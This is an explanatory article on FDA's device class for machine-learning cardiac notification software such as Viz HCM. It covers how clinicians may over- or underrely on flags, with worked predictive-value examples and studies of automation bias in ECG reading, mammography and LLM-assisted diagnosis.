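# Human-factors assessment as a safeguard against overreliance on AI medical notifications

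## Notification software and the decision to follow up

Some medical software analyses a routine test and alerts a clinician that the patient may have a condition nobody was looking for. The alert is called a flag, and the clinician has to decide whether to follow it up with a further examination, another test or a referral. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this notification software as a medical device. In August 2023 it created a device class for the kind used in cardiology and listed overreliance among the risks. Overreliance means giving an output more weight than its accuracy warrants for that patient.

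FDA named labelling and human-factors assessment as two measures against overreliance. Labelling is the instructions and warnings that come with a device. Human-factors assessment is the analysis and testing of how intended users understand and operate a device, with a focus on errors that could cause harm. The class began with Viz HCM, made by the San Francisco company Viz.ai.

### From electrocardiogram to follow-up

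Suppose a man of 48 has a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) before a minor operation. This cheap and common test uses electrodes on the skin to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles. The clinic reads the recording as usual. The Viz HCM software also analyses it, finds signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and sends a notification to a cardiologist's phone.

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) is an often inherited disease in which the heart muscle grows abnormally thick. The thickened muscle can obstruct blood flow out of the heart and trigger dangerous rhythms, but many people with the disease have no symptoms.

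The cardiologist decides what happens next. According to the workflow diagram in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, the agency's decision summary for the device, the cardiologist first reviews the patient's existing health records. This man's records might show years of high blood pressure, which also thickens the heart muscle, or a brother who died young. The cardiologist then either takes no further action on HCM or orders follow-up, which consists of a physical examination and imaging of the heart. The imaging is usually an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows how thick the walls are. No one confirms or excludes the disease before this follow-up.

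The decision can go wrong in two ways. If the cardiologist orders a scan because of the flag but the man's heart is healthy, he loses an afternoon and perhaps some sleep. If he has the disease and the software misses it, a clinician may be reassured by the lack of a flag and skip a scan that his symptoms or family history called for. FDA considers a missed case the device's primary risk and the risk of routine follow-up testing low.

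The mobile app sends a notification when the algorithm finds signs of HCM in a recording. A false positive therefore gives the cardiologist a result to check and question, while a missed case produces no notification and no obvious reason for a second look.

### What belongs to the class

The FDA defines the class "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" in section 870.2380 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The software must use machine learning, meaning developers train it on many recorded cases instead of writing its rules by hand. It suggests how likely a cardiovascular disease is. It identifies a single condition from non-invasive measurements that clinicians take in routine care. The definition excludes software that detects arrhythmias, or disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

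The definition also specifies that the output is a basis for further testing and is not of diagnostic quality, the two points that matter most for reliance. A flag can be far from a diagnosis. Tempus ECG-PH, a similar product that FDA cleared in August 2026, analyses an ECG for signs of pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. According to *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026), the software returns a yes or a no. Diagnosing the disease typically takes an echocardiogram and a catheter threaded into the right side of the heart.

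FDA assigns three-letter product codes to the devices in a class. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, a consultancy's reference page on the regulation, lists seven codes for this class. FDA's *Product Classification* database has entries for two newer codes, one for aortic stenosis and one for valvular regurgitation, bringing the total to at least nine.

| Code | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
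| QXO | General code for the class, first used for HCM | Abnormally thick heart muscle |
| QXX | Coronary artery disease | Narrowed arteries supplying the heart |
| QYE | Reduced ejection fraction | The heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat |
| SAT | Pulmonary hypertension | High pressure in the arteries of the lungs |
| SBQ | Atrial fibrillation risk | Likelihood of an irregular rhythm in the upper chambers |
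| SFR | Hypertension | High blood pressure |
| SHP | Cardiac amyloidosis | Protein deposits that stiffen the heart |
| SII | Aortic stenosis | A narrowed valve at the heart's main outlet |
| SIJ | Valvular regurgitation | A leaking heart valve |

Although atrial fibrillation is an arrhythmia, the title of its code refers to predicting risk, which is a different task from finding the arrhythmia on a tracing. The code is therefore less out of place than it looks.

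EchoNext, which analyses an ECG for several kinds of structural heart disease, is a harder case. RegDataLab's *510(k) K260332*, a page in a database of FDA clearances, dates its clearance to 8 June 2026 and gives its code as QXO, the same as Viz HCM's. Its maker, Pathway Labs, advertises clearance for six indications, including heart failure, valve disease and pulmonary hypertension, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to a single condition. Perhaps structural heart disease counts as one condition with six forms. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* is consistent with this, as it describes a tool that determines when a patient needs an echocardiogram, which would be one question with one answer. Either way, a flag that could refer to any of several diseases leaves the clinician with more to work out than a flag for HCM does.

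### Worklist software and diagnostic software

This class is easy to confuse with software that reorders a radiologist's worklist. Viz.ai founded that class too, with a product called ContaCT. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes software that analyses medical images and notifies chosen clinicians when a time-sensitive image is ready for review. The software doesn't mark any spot on the image or remove cases from the queue. A radiologist still reads every image, so the software mainly changes the order and timing, and if it misses an urgent scan, the usual harm is delay.

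Viz HCM can affect whether a patient gets a further test at all. A patient the software misses has no heart scan already waiting in a queue to be read, and will get a scan only if a clinician orders one for whatever reason.

Other software interprets the test itself. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI*, a survey of cleared devices, cites AliveCor's Corvair Monza, which produces a first automated reading of a 12-lead ECG for a clinician to review. The FDA typically clears such products under older codes for ECG interpretation. FDA (2025), a notice inviting public comments, makes a similar distinction in radiology, listing detection-and-diagnosis software and triage software as separate device types. A clinician can compare an automated reading with the tracing and correct it. A cardiologist who receives an HCM flag can also look at the tracing, but determining whether the patient has HCM requires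 a scan that has not yet been done.

### How one device set the rules for a class

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Class I devices need only general controls. Class II devices also need special controls, which FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices require premarket approval, a full review of each product before sale.

A new type of device falls into Class III automatically, however small its risk. Through De Novo classification, the manufacturer can ask FDA to place the device in a lower class. FDA chooses Class II if general controls alone would not give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness but it knows enough to add special controls that would. Once FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a reference point for others. As FDA explains in the radiology order, a later manufacturer can use the shorter 510(k)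 process by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The later product has to meet the same special controls.

FDA received Viz.ai's request for Viz HCM on 10 January 2023. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports that the classification has applied since 3 August 2023, but the formal order took effect only on 11 September 2026. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's news list, lists the order under 10 September. The delay made little practical difference because other companies were already using the class. RegDataLab's *QYE* lists 2025 clearances for reduced ejection fraction software from Bunkerhill Health and Anumana.

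The class has four special controls: clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; human-factors assessment; and labelling. FDA wrote them while reviewing one product for a fairly uncommon disease, but they now also govern software for high blood pressure, one of the most common conditions in medicine. How common a condition is strongly affects the chance that a flagged patient has it.

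### Four measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

A clinician looking at a flag needs the last of these. Sensitivity starts from patients whose disease is known, and the clinician is in the opposite position: the flag is known and the disease is in question. Positive predictive value follows from the other three measures:

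positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A hypothetical device with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, used on 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease, would flag 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are well. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags would be correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. Among 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 10% have the disease, the same device would produce 900 correct flags and 900 false ones, which raises the value to 50%. A cardiologist would therefore be right to give its flag much more weight in the clinic than in the general population.

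Interpreting the absence of a flag requires the same care. In the first population, 8,920 people receive no flag, and 10 of them are ill, or about one in 900. That is reassuring, but mostly because the disease is rare in this population, where one person in 100 has it. In the specialist clinic, about one unflagged patient in 82 has the disease. A missing flag is therefore less reassuring for a patient with suggestive symptoms or an affected parent, who resembles the people in the clinic more than the general population.

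In its decision summary, FDA calls false negatives the primary risk of Viz HCM and then reasons that the specificity is high enough to address it. But specificity is measured only in people without the disease. A program that never flagged anyone would have a specificity of 100% and would miss every patient with the disease. FDA may have meant false positives, but as written, its reasoning does not address the risk it considers most serious.

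### Four risks and their controls

FDA's table for the class pairs each risk to health with the measures that are supposed to reduce it.

| Risk to health | Measures against it |
|---|---|
| A false positive or false negative leads to wrong treatment or diagnosis | Clinical performance testing; non-clinical performance testing; labelling |
| Model bias, or failure to generalise to the intended patients, leads to wrong treatment or diagnosis | Clinical performance testing; labelling |
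| Someone uses the device on patients, inputs or hardware that it does not support | Labelling; human-factors assessment; software verification, validation and hazard analysis |
| Overreliance on device output for follow-up | Human-factors assessment; labelling |

Labelling appears in every row of FDA's table. Clinical performance testing appears in the first two rows but not in the row on overreliance. FDA gives no reason, but the clinical test of Viz HCM suggests one. The test ran the software on stored recordings and compared its output with what cardiologists found in the patients' charts and scans. This measured standalone performance, which is the software's accuracy without a clinician involved. Because nobody in the test decided whether to order a scan, it could not have shown whether clinicians would rely too much on a flag.

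Still, overreliance is hard to assess separately from clinical testing. Overreliance means giving an output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and clinical testing provides the accuracy figures. A cardiologist who takes a flag as near-proof of disease may or may not be relying on it too much, depending on the flag's positive predictive value among that cardiologist's patients. A human-factors test that left out this number could show that users understood the screen, but not that they gave the flag the right weight.

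In the radiology order, FDA identified a related risk, that clinicians would use a triage notice for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis. It addressed that risk through design verification and validation and labelling, and the special controls for that class do not mention human-factors assessment. By adding the assessment for cardiology, FDA asked manufacturers for evidence about users as well as software.

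The wording of the requirement is narrower than the risk, though. FDA's table lists overreliance for follow-up, but the special control requires the manufacturer to evaluate "the risk of misinterpretation of device output". Misinterpretation means misunderstanding an output, for instance reading a flag as a diagnosis. A cardiologist who knows that a flag is only a prompt, and says so when asked, may still skip the scan for the next patient because no flag appeared.

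## What counts as overreliance on a flag

A cardiologist overrelies on a flag by giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants, and underrelies on an output by giving it too little. Ordering a heart scan because of a false flag is not necessarily overreliance, because most flags for a rare disease are false and the software is meant to prompt follow-up. Identifying overreliance or underreliance requires a standard for how far a flag, or the lack of one, should have changed the cardiologist's mind.

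### The weight an output deserves

Probability theory gives such a standard in terms of odds. The odds of disease are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that the patient does not, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A test result multiplies the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) for a flag and (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity for the absence of a flag. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as in the earlier hypothetical device, a flag multiplies the odds by 9 and the absence of a flag divides them by 9.

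Suppose a man with no symptoms comes from a population in which 1% have HCM. A flag raises his odds of having it from 1:99 to 1:11, a chance of about 8%, the figure given earlier. Now suppose a 24-year-old woman has fainted during exercise and her father has HCM. Her cardiologist puts her chance of having it at 30% and books an echocardiogram. The software then analyses her ECG and raises no flag. Her odds fall from 3:7 to 1:21, a chance of about 4.5%.

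Whether either patient needs the scan depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to scan a healthy person. If it is 50 times as bad, a scan is worthwhile whenever the odds of disease are better than 1 to 50, or a chance of about 2%. The flag puts the man's chance above that threshold, and the woman's is above it even without a flag, so both should have the scan. These figures are invented, and few cardiologists would work them out during a clinic, but a decision that departs widely from such a calculation needs some other justification.

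The patient's records set the odds before the result, as the woman's family history does, and can also change the likelihood ratio. High blood pressure thickens the heart muscle too, so among people without HCM, the software might flag those with high blood pressure more often. If it wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 10%, a flag would multiply the odds of HCM by only 3 for a patient with high blood pressure. A cardiologist who gave every flag the same weight would then overrely on flags for these patients.

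Agreement with a wrong output is therefore a poor sign of overreliance. Among people like the man above, 11 flags in 12 are false. A cardiologist who scans all 12 patients agrees with 11 wrong outputs, but this isn't overreliance if the patients' records contain no reason to avoid a scan.

Agreeing with a correct output can still be overreliance. If the cardiologist cancels the young woman's scan because no flag appeared, the chance that she is healthy is 21 in 22. If she is, the software was right and nobody was harmed, but cancelling the scan was still a mistake given what the cardiologist knew. A hospital that looked only for bad outcomes would miss most decisions of this kind.

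### Terms from aviation and automation research

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on pilots and plant operators. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They called neglect of automation "disuse" and noted that false alarms commonly cause it. They argued that the underlying fault is often in the design, because whoever sets the trade-off between false alarms and misses does not consider how common the condition is.

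*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People often attribute overreliance to too much trust in the machine. Trust does make reliance more likely, but workload, lack of time and users' confidence in their own skill also affect it. A cardiologist may distrust a flag and still order the scan because there is no time to read the records.

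Lee and See compared trust with what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also described "resolution", which is how precisely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. A cardiologist has poor resolution if they trust flags in a specialist clinic, where half are correct, as much as flags in a general population, where one in 12 is.

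Their standard can be harsh on a clinician. Suppose a hospital's patients differ from those in the published study, and the software is less accurate for them. A cardiologist who trusts the published figure will give flags too much weight without having been careless. Wrong estimates of how useful the automated and manual options are can cause both misuse and disuse, according to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002). An accuracy figure for the hospital's own patients would help this cardiologist more than a warning to stay vigilant, which would do little.

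Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in pilots using flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, then studied it in students performing a simulated flight task. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Skitka and her colleagues applied both terms to people who had better evidence available and did not use it. They had told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were completely reliable.

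Clinicians seldom have such a clear conflict between a doubtful aid and a perfect instrument, because records can be incomplete and a family history may depend on what a patient remembers. Health care has nevertheless adopted the same terms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes commission errors as following incorrect AI advice despite contradictory clinical information. If nothing in the records contradicts a false flag, a cardiologist who follows it has made a commission error in the plain sense of the words, because the output was wrong, but has shown no automation bias.

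Complacency here means reduced checking. Researchers had usually studied it separately from automation bias until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explained both in a single account based on attention. The paper found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A cardiologist who receives flags during a busy clinic is in roughly that position.

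In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues later connected automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. By their definitions, skipping a scan because no flag appeared would suggest complacency, while Skitka and her colleagues would have called it automation bias. It is clearer to separate the terms by what the clinician does. A cardiologist who never opens the records is complacent, while one who reads them but disregards what they contain shows automation bias.

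Overreliance is different from misinterpretation. A doctor can understand an output perfectly and still rely on it too much. It is also possible to misinterpret an output without overrelying on it. For example, a doctor who mistakes an HCM flag for a sign of weak pumping may order an echocardiogram, which is also the right test for HCM.

### The case against "overreliance" and "complacency"

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) objected that calling users complacent passes judgement on them and that the term "over-reliance" can hide the real causes of their errors. If designers blame errors on complacency, they will prescribe training, which may not address the problem.

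The researchers' main example was software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. A specialist reader examines the X-ray and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The marks are only meant to draw attention to areas the reader might overlook. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software led some readers to miss cancers, and that this could happen even while readers reported distrusting it. To explain this, they suggested that readers might search the image less thoroughly, give the marks more weight than the designers intended, or demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose X-ray had no marks.

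The last of these can be sensible, because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If the marks lead to extra recalls, readers may become stricter about unmarked areas to keep the total manageable. They could then miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some that they would have caught without the software. Alberdi and colleagues also cited work suggesting that busy operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other tasks.

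The objection works well against treating every error as laziness. It is weaker against a definition based on weight, which leaves open why the clinician gave an output too much weight. A reader whose rule is reasonable for most X-rays may still give the lack of a mark too much weight for one woman. But some errors have nothing to do with overreliance. A reader who is tired or hurried after checking many false marks may miss a cancer that the software correctly marked, and more scepticism towards the marks would not help that reader.

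Alberdi and colleagues also drew on the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between "compliance", which is acting when a warning appears, and "reliance", which is holding back when none does. The distinction is useful for notification software because a clinician can respond well to flags and badly to their absence. In Meyer's narrow sense, however, overreliance would cover only the cancelled scan, whereas FDA's phrase "overreliance on device output for follow-up" reads more naturally as also covering an unnecessary scan.

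### Four decisions about follow-up

A 63-year-old man receives a flag for HCM. His records show 20 years of high blood pressure and an echocardiogram from six months ago, on which a cardiologist found the even thickening that high blood pressure tends to cause and no sign of HCM. A second cardiologist orders a new scan because of the flag alone. This is overreliance because the earlier scan is much better evidence than the flag. If the flag is false, it is also a commission error. The second cardiologist was complacent if they didn't check the records, or showed automation bias if they read them but followed the flag anyway. The needless scan also makes another patient wait longer for one.

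The young woman who fainted is in more danger. Her cardiologist had good reasons to book a scan but cancels it because no flag appeared. If she has HCM, this is an omission error, and she may go on exercising with a disease that can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. The reassurance could also make her slower to come back if she faints again. The breast-screening readers had a rule against this kind of decision. If they had decided to recall a woman before seeing the software's marks, they were not to change their minds afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues called breaking this rule "explicit diagnostic misuse".

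Too many false flags can lead a clinician to rely on flags too little. A cardiologist who has followed up 20 flags and found 20 healthy hearts may dismiss the next flag without opening the records. If that patient has HCM, the mistake is underreliance, and the patient suffers the same harm as if the software had missed the disease. This is not a commission or omission error as Skitka and her colleagues used the terms, because the advice was right. The run of false flags is also not strong evidence that the software is faulty. If one flag in 12 is correct, the chance that 20 in a row will be false is about 18%.

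Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen may have reacted similarly. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number the dispatchers identified. Hildt suggests that the many false alerts, poor training and a lack of trust may have contributed. No study has tested these explanations. The FDA's list of risks for the cardiology class does not include underreliance.

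The hardest case to classify is a family doctor who refers every flagged patient to a cardiologist without reading any records. If about 8% of these patients have HCM and a scan is worthwhile when the chance of HCM is above 2%, referral is right for most of them. The doctor overrelies on the flag only for patients whose records would have shown that referral was pointless, such as the man with the recent scan. The doctor could check more, but may have a good reason not to, since the cardiologist will read the records with more expertise.

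The arrangement fails if the cardiologist assumes that the family doctor has already checked. People tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call "social loafing", and Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the mere presence of a computer aid can have a similar effect. Even if the cardiologist checks everyone, other patients wait longer because 11 people without HCM arrive for each person who has it.

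### Which decisions are use errors

FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, defines the human-factors term "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. It counts as a use error only if the user did not expect the result, device failure was not the only cause, and the result harmed someone or could have.

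FDA (2026) announced the final version of this guidance on 29 May. In August the agency reissued its main human-factors guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The consultancy Research Collective reports that the August revision updated the definitions, so manufacturers should check the current wording.

On the 2022 wording, the four decisions come out as follows.

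| Decision | Did the manufacturer expect it? | Did the result differ from what the user expected? | Could it cause harm? | Use error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan ordered on a flag alone | The scan, yes; skipping the records, no | Probably not: the scan answers the question | Little | Probably not |
| Planned scan cancelled because no flag appeared | No | Yes, if the patient has HCM | Yes, serious harm | Yes |
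| Correct flag dismissed without reading the records | No | Yes | Yes, serious harm | Yes |
| Every flagged patient referred without reading the records | The referral, yes; skipping the records, no | Probably not | Little, mostly through delay | Probably not |

What counts as overreliance depends largely on how the manufacturer expects clinicians to respond to a flag. Ordering a scan after a flag fits the Viz HCM workflow even if the flag turns out to be false. An assessor could treat failure to read the patient's records as a separate departure from expected use, but would still have to show that it could cause harm. FDA defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and an unnecessary ultrasound scan barely meets that definition.

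If a cardiologist reads the records, considers a correct flag and wrongly decides against a scan, the mistake looks like one of clinical judgement and not a use error, because the cardiologist followed the expected steps in the workflow. The patient still suffers as much as one whose cardiologist never opened the records.

Cancelling the young woman's scan meets every condition if she has HCM. The output is meant to prompt further testing, so the manufacturer would not expect a doctor to cancel a test the patient needed for other reasons because no flag appeared. The cardiologist believed she was healthy and expected to spare her a scan, but the cancellation left her disease undiagnosed. Device failure was not the only cause, because the cancellation contributed along with the software's failure to detect the disease.

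If she is healthy, the definition's wording causes a problem, because it includes harm that "could" occur but describes an unexpected result as one that did occur. Read literally, it makes the same cancellation a use error for the one woman in 22 who has HCM but not for the other 21. An assessor testing the software with invented patients would have to ignore the literal reading and count the cancellation as a use error because of what it could lead to.

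An assessor could also overlook the decision about whether to keep the woman's appointment. FDA defines a task as one or more interactions between a user and a device, and a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. A wrong decision about the appointment could cause serious harm, but her cardiologist received no notification and didn't use the app. An assessor who listed the tasks by going through the app screen by screen would therefore miss the decision.

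## How clinicians come to rely on automated findings

Doctors had computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs) long before they had flags for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). The machine prints an interpretation, such as "atrial fibrillation", on the tracing. These readings were widespread by 2009, when *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* described misreadings as common and harmful to doctors' own interpretations. ECGs are a good place to look for reliance on software because a doctor who accepts a wrong reading has the evidence against it on the same sheet.

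*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, covered 988 patients whose ECGs software had classified as showing one of these two rhythm disorders. The classification was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left the error uncorrected in 36 of those cases (40%), and 12 patients wrongly took anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. The study relied on past patient records and covered only one interpretation program. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation about a quarter of the time.

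Doctors often overrule the software. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analysed 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians had changed about 30% of the automated readings. They made more changes to ECGs recorded outside normal working hours. This counts against the idea that tired doctors accept whatever the software reports, although the difference may arise because patients who need an ECG at night are sicker. The 30% figure measures how often physicians disagreed with the software, and some of their changes may have been mistakes.

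Doctors may leave a wrong automated reading uncorrected for several reasons. They may trust the software because it has usually been right, may have seen its answer before looking at the tracing, or may lack the time, skill or courage to contradict it.

### A run of correct outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs broadly from no suspicion of cancer to strong suspicion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software before they were tested with 40 more, 12 of which were wrong.

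| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they come from comparing different mammograms. If the 12 images were harder than the others, the gaps overstate the effect of the advice. Some of the errors would have happened anyway, and the experiment can't show how many because no one read the images without suggestions. It also can't isolate the effect of the 10 correct suggestions shown first, because every radiologist saw them. The radiologists might have followed wrong advice just as often without them.

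*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions in different orders. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. A good record probably builds trust over months of use, but there is only weak experimental evidence that a short run of correct suggestions does.

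Trusting an aid that has been right ten times in a row is reasonable up to a point. An aid that errs a quarter of the time would still produce such a run about 6% of the time, so the run makes that error rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out. It is a mistake to treat the run as proof that the next output needs no checking.

When a disease is rare, cardiologists come to trust the absence of a flag from notification software, whether or not the software detects the disease well. In the general-population example, where 1% of people have HCM, 11 flags in 12 are false, so a cardiologist who follows them up is unlikely to think the software infallible. But nearly all the patients without flags are free of the disease. A program that never flagged anyone would have almost as good a record. It would be right about 99 patients in 100 and would have about a 60% chance of going 50 patients without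 a miss. The cardiologist also seldom learns of a miss, because most unflagged patients never have the scan that would reveal it.

### Outputs seen before the evidence

People who see an estimate before making their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the researchers deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations wrong. Readers who saw the wrong recommendation first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Readers who gave their own opinion before seeing the recommendation abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

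The order made little difference to these numbers, but the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. A radiologist who sees wrong advice first and then gives a wrong answer might have made that mistake alone, whereas one who drops a correct answer after seeing the advice was clearly swayed by it. The 33.9% is therefore the better evidence that wrong advice changes minds, and it suggests that forming an opinion first is not enough protection.

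*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected this of laypeople and were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

In the Viz HCM workflow, the cardiologist sees a flag before reviewing the records, and so opens them already thinking about HCM. A history of high blood pressure, which might otherwise seem enough to explain a thick heart muscle, can then seem incidental. But the flag is meant to come first, because without it the cardiologist might never open the records.

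The case of the young woman who fainted during exercise is the reverse. Her cardiologist had decided on a scan before the software analysed her ECG, much as the readers in Pesapane's study had answered correctly before they saw the wrong recommendation. Those readers abandoned their correct answer about a third of the time. It is not known whether a cardiologist would cancel a booked scan as easily, since the absence of a flag is a much weaker prompt than a recommendation on the screen.

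### The time it takes to check

Checking an output takes effort that the clinician could spend on another patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. Skitka and colleagues had suspected something similar in their aviation research, writing that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have (quoted in *Black Box Warning*).

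The effort of checking an HCM flag varies widely. The check takes a minute if the records contain a recent echocardiogram, but without one the records can't settle whether the patient has the disease. Ordering a scan may be quicker than reading ten years of notes, so a busy cardiologist is tempted to order one whenever a flag appears, while the quickest course when there is no flag is to do nothing.

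Eye-tracking can show whether readers look less carefully when they use AI. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the results in July 2026. Of the 60 cases in the final set, the AI was right about 32, missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false suspicion in 14.

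On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also made slightly fewer fixations per second (0.44 instead of 0.47), and each was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences of 4% to 6% are unlikely to explain a loss of almost half their sensitivity. More likely, the readers looked at many of these cancers and decided not to recall the women.

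Readers surprisingly recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked when they used the AI than when they worked alone, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did when the AI displayed three false marks. Those marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

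The order of the readings could also explain both results. Everyone read without AI first and with it second. If the readers had become stricter about whom to recall by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, whatever the AI displayed. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI did find would help to separate the two explanations, since a general shift towards strictness should have lowered sensitivity there as well. The researchers called the work a pilot and urged caution in interpreting it.

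Concentrating on marked areas can also be an efficient use of time. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were better at telling which women had cancer when they used AI. They spent more time on the areas that the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps patients on average but poses some risk to a woman whose cancer is in an unmarked area.

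Clinicians can still rely too heavily on automated findings when they have more time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

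Physicians given access to sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given access to flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the other. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors did not noticeably discourage its use.

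The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average difference, or 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial measured only how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. Physicians working alone might have scored between the two groups or outside that range. Following a language model's argument also differs from accepting a flag, because the model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, whereas a flag only raises a suspicion.

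### Inexperience

To check an output, a clinician needs knowledge of the disease, a practised eye, or memories of similar patients. Beginners have less of all three. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists false suggestions that put mammograms in too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists moved further towards the error than the others did. The researchers' measure of this bias averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

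In Pesapane's experiment, reliance also fell with experience, but much less steeply. When readers saw a wrong recommendation first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, the odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were 0.09 times those among the juniors. According to the paper, this result needs confirming in a larger group. The residents also worked from written descriptions of breast images, so they could not use much of the visual skill that comes with experience.

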